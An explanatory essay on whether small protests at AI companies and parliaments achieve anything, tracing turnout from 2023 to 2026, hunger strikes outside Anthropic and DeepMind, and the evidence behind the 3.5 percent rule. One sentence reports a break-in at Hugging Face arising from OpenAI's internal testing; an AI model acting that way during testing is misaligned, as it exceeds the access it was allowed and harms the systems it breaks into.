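# Do small protests at AI labs and parliaments achieve anything?

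## What counts as a small protest, and what it could achieve

On 20 October 2026, about two dozen people stood outside the San Francisco office of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and called for a freeze on AI development. Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Activists rallied the same day across 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

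Most protests about AI look roughly like this one. Since 2023, people who fear that companies will build machines they cannot control, or who object to what AI is already doing to jobs, privacy and electricity bills, have been gathering outside AI companies and parliaments, usually a few dozen at a time. About two dozen people also attended a rally a month before the October one, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The largest protest up to that point, a London march in February 2026, drew some 300 people.

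The slogan of the 20 October walkout was "Freeze AI Now", but the organisers did not expect a freeze that week. None followed, and less than five weeks later a hunger striker outside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made much the same request. *Our Plan*, by Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the walkout, devotes 2026 to building a base of supporters, 2027 to assembling a coalition, 2028 to making AI an election issue and 2029 to pressing a new president and Congress. It aims for binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. On that timetable, the turnout of two dozen people in San Francisco should be judged by whether more come next time.

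### Kinds of protest

A small protest here means a picket, rally or vigil of up to about a hundred people. Picketers stand at the entrance to a workplace, where staff and visitors have to pass them. Stop AI (2025), for example, announced a protest outside OpenAI's office from 4:30 to 6:30 on a Friday afternoon, when people go home. A rally, such as the October event, is a gathering where speakers address the crowd and any cameras present. A vigil is quieter, and its point is that people stay in one place for hours, days or, in rare cases, years.

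A hunger striker refuses food in support of a demand. Most do it in public, so a hunger strike is often a vigil as well. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old on hunger strike outside Anthropic, reached a tenth day on 2 December 2026. Callender wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists further demands, including that Anthropic put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Few protesters are as specific as Callender about what would satisfy them. There are eight conditions in all, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), and Callender promised to stop if any one of them were met.

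Any of these can become civil disobedience, meaning deliberate and open law-breaking. Before one Stop AI protest, the group said at least six people would sit in front of OpenAI's doors and risk arrest, and police arrested three for trespassing, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

### Who protests, and for what

Five groups come up again and again.

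- PauseAI, an international group that dates from 2023, wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty, as two of its organisers explain (da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*).
- Stop AI, whose founders left PauseAI's circle in 2024 after a quarrel over law-breaking that Fortune (2026) describes, wants OpenAI shut down and a permanent government ban on artificial general intelligence, its term for smarter-than-human AI.
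- Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause work on the most advanced models if every other major lab credibly does the same.
- Pull the Plug, which a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up in Britain in late 2025, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.
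- Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched in August 2026, wants federal legislation that would give Americans what Irreplaceable calls a say, a stake and a slowdown.

Some of these demands are much harder to grant than others. A treaty needs governments to agree, including rival ones, but a chief executive could quickly meet part of Stop the AI Race's demand by publishing one sentence. The writer Robin Sloan joined one of its marches for that reason, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Publishing the sentence would be only a first step. Michael Trazzi of Stop the AI Race told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that enforcement could follow once everyone had agreed.

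### From a small crowd to a result

Protesters hope above all to change a law or a company's conduct. If they don't achieve that, they may still get officials' attention, get into the news, shift public opinion or recruit new members. Protesting may also change the protesters themselves in lasting ways. These results come about differently, and the effect of crowd size on them ranges from large to almost none.

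The size of a protest probably matters most to politicians. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. A large crowd is evidence of such support, while two dozen people are evidence of only two dozen votes. Da Rui and Fournes treat protests as signals of how big and how serious a constituency is. They borrow a list from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, of what protesters need to display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). Twenty sober, well-informed constituents who have taken a day off work lack numbers but can show the other three, which may be enough to get a meeting with a legislator, if not a vote.

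Companies have no voters, so protesters have to pressure them in other ways, such as by embarrassing them. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), Callender says that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic. If that is right, one person is enough to create pressure, as long as reporters are still interested in week six.

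Small protests may also influence a lab's staff. On 3 March 2026 protesters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon (background to the deal in Local News Matters, 2026). Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a handful of people, presumably employees, walking in and out and carefully avoiding eye contact. They may have been uncomfortable, or this may be how most people walk past a picket. Some staff are certainly sympathetic. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an internationally agreed means of slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even a small picket can reach such people, since they pass it twice a day. It is harder to say whether it persuades anyone who had not already made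 up their mind.

News coverage depends less on turnout than one might expect. At least four outlets wrote about Callender, who was mostly alone. Stop AI made national headlines in 2025 when someone from its members' legal defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage. An earlier KQED report describes the incident. The members were awaiting trial over their protests at OpenAI, so a handful of people protesting outside an office led, through the court case, to a far bigger story than the protests themselves. The October rally is a less clear case. KQED covered a crowd of two dozen, but the rally was part of an action across 50 cities, and the same crowd might have drawn no reporter on its own.

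A small protest could also affect public opinion, mainly through coverage, because far more people read about it than walk past it. That coverage may not help the protesters' cause. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks when describing events in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland, presenting them to readers as a joke.

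A small protest could also help recruit people for a larger one. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer at the February march in London that "what seemed like a tiny protest eight months ago was leading to this". The earlier protest had drawn a few dozen people, so growth on that scale would be a considerable achievement. But Pull the Plug, which co-organised the march, had formed since then, and AI had been in the headlines all week. The earlier protest may have helped build the march, but a group that had held no protest the previous summer might have drawn as many people.

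Of all a protest's effects, its effect on the participants depends least on the size of the crowd, because nobody outside has to notice the protest. After the London march, participants shared hot food and held an assembly about their fears and hopes. One of them, writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), valued this as a small model of the society they wanted. An afternoon like that might keep someone active for years, but a warm account written within days of the event can't show whether it does.

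### Telling an effect from a coincidence

The effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers call what would have happened the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If Congress passes a freeze in 2027, for example, judging whether the protesters outside OpenAI's office helped means estimating what Congress would have done without them. If a senator announces a bill the morning after a picket, but her staff had finished drafting it in the summer, the picket had no effect on the bill, despite the timing.

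The effect of AI protests is unusually hard to isolate, because the events that prompt them also alarm politicians. Axios traced the momentum for a slowdown in July 2026 to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities. Fortune (2026) pointed to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that came out of OpenAI's internal testing and apparently caused alarm inside and outside the labs. Irreplaceable launched the following month. Protest and political concern could both have grown that year without either causing the other.

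Influence can also run backwards. The organisers' page for the October walkout, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders from 3 September, Senator Chris Murphy from 9 September, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI from 12 and 14 September, all of them warning about the technology or its pace. The organisers were using what powerful people had said to bring out a crowd. Anyone who charted protests against political statements that autumn would see the two rise together, and in this instance the statements came first. (Smaller protests in earlier years may have helped to prompt them. The chart would not show that either.)

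The same page describes how a million people gathered in Central Park in June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." The wording implies that the march led to the retreat. The march may have contributed, but it was about forty thousand times the size of the crowd outside OpenAI.

Ideally, researchers would choose at random which cities get a protest. Organisers are unlikely to agree to this, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which similar cities differ by chance. The standard example is rain. If it rains in one of two similar cities on the morning of a rally, people there stay at home.

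Rain can then serve as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes turnout and, the researcher assumes, affects the outcome in no other way. The sum is simple. Say that dry cities average 200 protesters and 30 letters to Congress the week after, while wet cities average 100 protesters and 20 letters (the numbers are invented). Divide the difference in letters by the difference in protesters:

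(30 − 20) / (200 − 100) = 0.1 letters per protester.

This method works only if rain affects the outcome solely by changing turnout, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. If people stuck indoors on a wet day also write more letters, the estimate is wrong. The method also has a limit that matters for pickets, which is that it estimates the effect of extra protesters at events that went ahead. A downpour that sends home eight of twenty-four people may have no measurable effect, and rain provides little evidence about whether the picket was worth holding at all.

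Many lists of protests come from newspaper archives, which can introduce selection bias, the error that arises when the cases a researcher studies differ from the ones left out. If reporters cover only the liveliest tenth of pickets, a study of the archive will make small protests as a whole look more effective than they are.

### Three views

One view is that officials and executives respond to crowds big enough to threaten them, so a few dozen protesters matter only if they become many thousands. Another is that a few committed people can be enough, because what they give up, or how long they stay, shows how serious they are. A third is that small protests do little, and sometimes do harm by making a widely shared worry look like a niche interest.

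These views differ on whether a legislator or executive who sees two dozen protesters concludes that few people care or that a few care a great deal. They also differ on whether small protests lead to larger ones, since the tiny protest Miller remembered may have caused the later march or merely preceded it. Finally, they differ on whether publicity helps, because someone who first hears of the danger from a story about a hunger striker may become more or less inclined to take it seriously.

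## The record of AI safety protests since 2023

Protests about the dangers of advanced AI have grown from two people in May 2023 to perhaps a thousand in November 2026. The growth was uneven, and the attendance data are limited, because organisers supplied several of the figures and published none for many other protests.

### The first protests

In May 2023 Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old research engineer, put up a banner outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They were alone, with a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies, as Foot reported in *Watch out! The robots are coming* (2023). They wanted a worldwide moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They planned to stand outside DeepMind on a Friday and the following Monday. They would spend the weekend in between recruiting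 outside a London conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom were already worried about AI.

A few days later, on 24 May, Sam Altman spoke in a 985-seat hall at University College London. The queue stretched down most of a city block, past half a dozen young men with signs telling OpenAI to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (Fortune China, 2023). Vincent (2023), in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, reported "a handful" of protesters. One of them, an Oxford student called Gideon Futerman, told Vincent that Altman might be selling a grift, and that he very much hoped this was true.

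PauseAI's list of its early protests includes this protest but notes that it was not officially PauseAI's. The list has fifteen entries between May 2023 and February 2024, including four in London within six weeks in the summer of 2023, one at the UN building in New York and one in Melbourne. The entries give dates and places but not attendance, so readers can't tell a protest of two people from one of fifty.

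### Protests in several countries at once

PauseAI's first coordinated international protest took place on 21 October 2023, eleven days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* (PauseAI, 2023), listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen, with a separate group, Align the World, running the Ottawa event. The protests went ahead, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023), but the organisers seem to have published no turnout for any city. "Largest" may have meant the number of cities. Protests followed at Bletchley Park on 1 November and at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024.

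The next international protest took place on 13 May 2024, a week before the second AI summit, held in Seoul. PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. They wanted governments to regulate AI companies and to freeze development of new cutting-edge models until the companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported about 20 people outside Britain's science and technology ministry in London. Futerman, who had stood outside Altman's talk a year earlier, gave a speech. If all thirteen countries had matched London's turnout, the total would have been about 260, fewer than marched in London alone in February 2026.

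In February 2025 PauseAI organised protests around the AI summit in Paris. PauseAI says these were even larger than its earlier protests and that Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took part for the first time, but it gives no attendance figures. The number of countries is a weak measure of size, since a single volunteer is enough to add one.

### Google DeepMind, June 2025

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI returned to DeepMind's London office with a much narrower demand. It still ultimately wanted a moratorium, but this time it asked Google to publish prompt and transparent reports of its safety testing. In PauseAI's view, Google had promised to do this and then failed to do it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 60 people came, and PauseAI called it its biggest protest yet.

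That claim is plausible. Miller, who by then was running the British branch, recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the largest protest until about then had drawn fewer than 50 people, so either the June crowd set the record or the figure of 60 is a little high. Transformer later put it at "just a few dozen". Many of the protesters may have travelled to London for PauseAI's first training conference, which brought together around 60 volunteers from around the world the same month, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. If so, the record turnout came from gathering existing supporters in one city.

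### The marches of 2026

The first protest too large to meet the definition of a small one was the march on 28 February 2026 through King's Cross, the part of London where several AI companies have offices. PauseAI's British branch organised it with Pull the Plug and other groups. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, asking the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Some marchers also campaigned on citizens' assemblies, data centres and artists' livelihoods.

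A San Francisco march past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was planned for three weeks later. On 11 July, another march in the city went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, under a large "Stop the AI Race" banner. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, put the crowd in the hundreds but gave no more precise figure.

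In September PauseAI's British supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, dates the protest to Tuesday the 15th, while International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday the 16th. Foot, who spoke to Miller for a local London paper, is probably more reliable, unless people protested on both days. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign in the days before, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and about an Anthropic researcher who thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Yet the San Francisco rallies that September and October drew only about two dozen people each.

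Irreplaceable's October walkout is hard to rank by size because KQED counted the crowd in only one of the 50 locations, San Francisco. If two dozen people turned out at each, the total would be 1,200, more than at any single march so far. But San Francisco has more AI activists than most cities, and some of the other rallies may have been tiny.

November was the busiest month. On the 19th, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that at least four were arrested for blocking the front doors, but most of the crowd had gone home by then. Two days later, PauseAI held a rally in London for a formal moratorium on advanced AI, which it called its largest so far. Around 1,000 people attended, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street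 Over AI* (Mills, 2026). That figure may be unreliable, because Mills does not say who counted and the report appeared on a small AI news site more than two weeks after the event.

On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Mills put this crowd at "hundreds", so it was probably smaller than the one a fortnight earlier.

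### The hunger strikes

Hunger strikes began in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, refused food outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He also delivered a letter to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, asking him to stop developing the most advanced AI. According to TechSpot, Reichstadter's example led Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to start a hunger strike outside DeepMind in London.

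Both strikes ended without either company halting its work. Trazzi later campaigned with Stop the AI Race. Reichstadter was back outside Anthropic fourteen months later and was among the people police arrested there on the day of the share sale.

Elliot Callender's strike at Anthropic began on 23 November, four days after those arrests. Pho describes 30 November as day eight and 2 December as day ten, which both imply that start date. TechSpot reported in a headline on 27 November that Callender was entering his third day, which would mean he began on the 25th, but the headline was out of date because the article relied on an update he gave on his third day.

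A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. When Callender's strike ends, it may be hard to say whether it succeeded, because four of his eight conditions for stopping require nothing from Anthropic or any government. For instance, he would leave if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he decided his time was better spent elsewhere. If Anthropic met his easiest demand, a warning on its products that AI might kill everyone, he intended to take the same demand to OpenAI.

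### The main protests

| Date | Place | Organiser | Demand | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Moratorium on systems beyond GPT-4 | 2 | Foot |
| 24 May 2023 | University College London | Individual activists | OpenAI to abandon artificial general intelligence | About 6 | Fortune China; Vincent ("a handful") |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities in six countries | PauseAI and others | A pause | No figure | – |
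| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | Regulation, and a freeze on new advanced models | About 20 in London, no total | Gordon |
| February 2025 | Several countries, around the Paris summit | PauseAI | A pause | No figure | – |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Prompt reports of safety tests | About 60 | A tally by an observer of AI protests; Transformer ("a few dozen") |
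| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter (hunger strike) | Anthropic to stop developing the most advanced AI | 1 striker | TechSpot |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Michaël Trazzi (hunger strike) | Followed Reichstadter's example | At least 1 striker | TechSpot |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Company heads to back a pause; a public say over AI | About 300 | Transformer; PauseAI ("more than 300") |
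| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race, with PauseAI supporters | An end to the race for the most powerful AI | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze, and federal rules | About 24 at OpenAI, no total | KQED |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others | An end to AI development | More than 100 | Pho |
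| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | A formal moratorium | About 1,000 | Unclear; reported by Mills |
| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Elliot Callender (hunger strike) | An end to work on self-improving AI | 1 striker, for a time 2 | Pho; TechSpot |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and data centres | Hundreds | Mills |

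### How many people marched in February?

The London march of 28 February is the best documented of these protests, but estimates of its size range from a hundred to thousands. The lowest is "a group of 100 activists" at the opening rally, from Evans (2026) in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile column evidently about this event. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and PauseAI said more than 300. Another attendee, sayyesdono, wrote of "a few hundred" in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. Pull the Plug said 500. The participant who wrote for Extinction Rebellion UK remembered marching with "thousands of other people".

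Most of these counts are compatible because they measure different things. Evans described the crowd before it set off, and people often join marches late. Pull the Plug's 500 covered the whole day, including anyone who came only for the discussion and hot food at the assembly afterwards. A day's total can't be lower than the peak attendance and is usually higher.

Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) repeated the figure of 500 without its explanation. It reported that "up to 500 protesters" marched through King's Cross, which Pull the Plug had not claimed.

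The claim of "thousands" can't be defended in the same way. It would require at least 2,000 people, nearly seven times Transformer's estimate, and PauseAI is very unlikely to have missed that many. PauseAI had every reason to announce a big number but gave one just over 300, so about 300 is the most credible figure. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer was probably not lying, since 300 people filling a London street may well feel like thousands to someone marching among them.

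Any claim about growth depends on which attendance figure is used for the February march. If 300 people marched, the rally of 21 November was more than three times as large, and if 500 did, it was twice as large. If thousands really marched in February, the movement had shrunk by November.

The organisers' superlatives need similar care. PauseAI called the February march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. The word "specifically" matters because far more people joined the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors, which lasted months and had the use of AI as one of their main grievances. Reports published far from a protest can also exaggerate a small crowd. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, told Telugu readers of a huge protest in London on 5 December, but Mills saw hundreds at the same march.

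### What the growth shows

The largest known London crowds grew from 2 in May 2023 to about 20 a year later, 60 in June 2025, 300 in February 2026 and 1,000 that November. Excluding the first, which is too small to be a useful baseline, crowds grew fiftyfold in thirty months, doubling about every five months. If the November crowd was really 600, the doubling time is about six months. Miller told Foot in September that PauseAI had grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI", which is roughly right for London.

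But this series includes only record crowds, so it could only rise. Miller also said in February that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last". Even if that were true of PauseAI, it was not true of AI protests in general, because small protests have continued since the larger marches began. The two San Francisco rallies of about two dozen people came after a march of hundreds in the same city, and Callender started his largely solitary strike two days after the rally of a thousand.

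It is also doubtful that the earlier protests caused much of the growth. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's own organisers expect that "AI progress itself will be the primary driver of our growth", and see their group as the natural place for worried people to end up. The sign-ups of September 2026 fit that account well. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days of alarming news, after three years in which protests had brought in supporters far more slowly. The rally of 21 November came about two months later, and even if only 20,000 people had signed up in September, one in twenty of them would have been enough to make up the whole crowd.

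The breadth of the coalition seems to have drawn many people to the February march. They included picture-book illustrators angry about the copying of their work, people worried about the water that data centres use, and people who feared human extinction. The news that week was about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following the story.

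The turnout of 300 is a poor measure of support for a pause, because it included at least two people who objected to the tone or message of the protest. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one attendee complained that the event felt like a general left-wing protest against big tech, which the writer did not want to support. Another attendee, Sayyesdono, had nearly the opposite complaint, that there was too much talk of doom and of how transformative AI would be.

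The December march went further in this direction. Pull The Plug's sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered supporters a choice of climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Its case against AI covered misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, but not extinction. Some placards did warn of extinction, but a total that combines this crowd with PauseAI's counts people who want different things.

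Adding up turnouts also counts some people more than once. Futerman was at the London protests of 2023 and 2024, Reichstadter was outside Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, and a speaker from Stop the AI Race addressed Irreplaceable's rally in October. With crowds of two dozen, a few regulars make up a large share of the total.

Those regulars may still be the best evidence that the tiny early protests mattered. Miller joined a one-person protest. Three years later he was directing the organisation that people joined when the news turned alarming, and that then held the largest rally so far. Somebody else might have built such a group without ever protesting outside DeepMind, and the alarming news would have come either way. But in September 2026 PauseAI already existed, with local organisers and some practice at holding protests, and it had begun with pickets that almost nobody attended.

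## The view that numbers decide, and the 3.5 percent rule

People who think numbers decide see three years of pickets that almost nobody attended as a public display of weakness. They reason that legislators want to keep their seats, so they need to know how many voters care about an issue enough to act on it. People will tell a pollster that they are worried about almost anything, but turning up at a protest takes effort, so a big crowd suggests a much bigger number of sympathisers at home.

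A legislator could estimate that number by simple division. Suppose she assumes that one sympathiser in a thousand will come to a rally (the rate is invented). The two dozen people outside OpenAI in October would then stand for

24 / 0.001 = 24,000 supporters

in a region of more than seven million people. If she had previously guessed that 200,000 people there wanted a freeze on AI, the rally has hurt the cause, because without it she would still believe in the 200,000. On this view a tiny protest can be worse than none. The harm depends on how many people the organisers invited, though. Irreplaceable advertised its walkout across the country, so the people who stayed away count against it. Nobody expects a crowd around a hunger striker.

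A small turnout may also put off recruits. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, gave an example in a talk, *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*. If invited to an evening demonstration, Chenoweth would look out of the window half an hour after it was due to start. Chenoweth would stay at home if there were six people in the square, but might join if there were 6,000.

The same argument applies outside democracies. *Power in Numbers* (DeNardo, 1985) develops a general theory of strategy for protests, uprisings and rebellions against incumbent regimes. A dictator doesn't have to fear voters but still needs soldiers, clerks and workers to turn up and obey, and fewer are left to do so as more of them join the protests. The 3.5 percent rule, the best-known figure for how large a crowd has to be, comes from research on struggles against incumbent regimes.

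### From 5 percent to 3.5

In 1995 the political scientist Mark Lichbach published an article, *The 5% Rule*, and a book, *The Rebel's Dilemma*. According to Climate Words' summary, he argued that no government could carry on as before once 5 percent of its population was challenging it, but also that no movement could mobilise that many people. The second claim rests on free riding. As Latzko explained in a review of the book, people benefit from a successful rebellion whether or not they took part, so they have little reason to join.

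Free riding is also a reason to doubt the legislator's division. If a treaty prevented an AI catastrophe, it would protect people who stayed at home as much as people who protested outside OpenAI. Someone could want the treaty badly and never attend a protest, so low turnout is weak evidence of low concern. But every cause that seeks a public benefit has this problem, and some draw large crowds anyway.

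Chenoweth revisited Lichbach's figure using data collected with Maria Stephan, a fellow political scientist, and presented the result in the 2013 talk. The data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. No campaign had failed after gaining the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population, and every campaign that passed that threshold was nonviolent. Many others had succeeded with far fewer people.

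According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, and it counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. The American civil rights movement is excluded because it sought reform. India's independence movement counts as a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave.

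The minimum of 1,000 participants for inclusion in the data is also the reported size of the largest AI safety rally so far. Campaigns that never grew beyond a few dozen people are not in the data, so the data can't show whether such campaigns work.

Chenoweth explained in a note to the written version of the talk (2013) that the participation figure is the highest number of people observed directly confronting the opponent, not a running total. For a nonviolent campaign this usually means the largest demonstration, and for an armed one the maximum number of fighters, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. People who only signed a petition or gave money don't count. Chenoweth calls the visible crowd "the tip of the iceberg", assuming that many people help in these less visible ways.

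Very few campaigns reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) report in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* that only 106 of the campaigns in the data were primarily nonviolent. A little over half of these succeeded, and Chenoweth says most of the successful ones never reached the threshold. So fewer than 30 can have reached it, and perhaps many fewer.

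The perfect record in the 2013 data covers too few cases to show whether campaigns that cross the 3.5 percent line always succeed or only usually do. If 20 campaigns crossed it, and such campaigns really fail one time in ten, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent.

### How far away an AI picket is

In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is nearly 12 million people, and in Britain it is about 2.4 million.

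To reach 3.5 percent of the national population, the crowd outside OpenAI in October would have to grow 500,000-fold, and the London rally of 21 November 2,400-fold. If London's record crowds kept doubling every five months, they would reach the British threshold in the summer of 2031, but hardly any movement keeps growing as fast as it did while gaining its first few hundred members.

Irreplaceable's precedent, the nuclear freeze march of 1982, also fell far short of 3.5 percent, drawing about 0.4 percent of the American population. If that march worked, a protest movement doesn't need 3.5 percent to succeed.

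### The exceptions

As late as 2019, Chenoweth said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*, that 3.5 percent of the population "guarantees a successful campaign". The interview's example was 11.5 million Americans refusing to cooperate for nine to 18 months, which is much more than one large march.

In April 2020 Chenoweth published a more careful account, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which said that the figure describes a sample of past movements and is not necessarily a prescription. Organisation, momentum, leadership and staying power probably matter about as much as turnout, and often come before it. At least one movement had also broken the rule. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though it mobilised more than 6 percent of the population at its peak.

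Brunei is a second exception. A campaign there failed in 1962 even though 4 percent of the population took part, according to Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that corrected its own use of the rule after learning of the two cases. Both campaigns were brief and took place in very small countries, against monarchs with heavy foreign support. These conditions may explain the failures, but they also mean that a government with strong enough foreign support can survive a campaign that passes the threshold.

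Hong Kong is harder to classify. The New World, a British magazine, called it a spectacular counterexample to the 3.5 percent rule, because some two million of about seven million inhabitants joined the protests and did not win democracy. Relative to population, the crowd was one of the largest in history. But the government did withdraw the extradition bill that had set off the protests.

Large crowds may also be less effective than they used to be. Harvard Magazine reports that the success rate of civil resistance campaigns fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to below 34 percent since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this partly to governments learning from one another and partly to movements relying on street protest alone. Large protests also convey less urgency now that they are easier to organise.

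### Did the crowds cause the victories?

Chenoweth's story about the window suggests an objection to the rule. If people wait to see whether a protest is going well before they join, the largest crowds will gather around campaigns that are already winning. A turnout of 3.5 percent might then be a sign that a campaign is winning for some other reason.

Rupert Read made a similar point in 2019 as a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, as Matthews (2020) recounts in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*. Read said the movements that passed 3.5 percent had never aimed for it. In his view, they were trying to speak to a broad public, and the turnout was a side effect of doing that well. Comparing peak crowds with outcomes can't show which came first, which is one reason researchers use chance events such as rain.

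Chenoweth and Stephan's data may also be missing failed campaigns. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that nonviolent campaigns that fizzled out are the most likely to have gone unrecorded. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn their main finding, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones.

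The 3.5 percent figure is less affected by failed campaigns missing from the data, because a campaign that put one person in 29 on the streets is hard to overlook. The missing failures were probably small. If so, small campaigns succeeded even less often than the data suggest, and the link between size and success is stronger than it looks.

The most important objection for AI protests is that the campaigns in the data were trying to remove rulers. Matthews points out that none of the nonviolent campaigns took place in the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. A ruler falls when the people who enforce his orders stop doing so. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd demanding Slobodan Milošević's resignation, and one officer explained that he knew his children would be in it. A campaign for an AI treaty doesn't depend on police disobeying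 orders.

Elected governments also have gentler ways to defuse a protest. As Matthews describes, they can grant a few of the demands, offer the leaders a position, or hand the issue to a bureaucracy. For example, a minister might respond to a huge march for an AI pause by setting up an advisory board.

Extinction Rebellion's American website claimed that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" when 3.5 percent of the population protests. New Zealand came close to testing this on 27 September 2019, when an estimated 170,000 people, 3.5 percent of the population, joined a climate strike. Parliament passed a major climate law six weeks later, but the government had introduced the bill in May, so the test is inconclusive. The strike also lasted only one day, while fuller versions of the rule require a sustained campaign. When asked in 2016 whether the findings held for reform movements in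 democracies, Chenoweth said "we don't know yet".

### The rule as a target

In 2025 and 2026, organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump tried to reach the 3.5 percent threshold. "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent" became a common refrain among them, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026).

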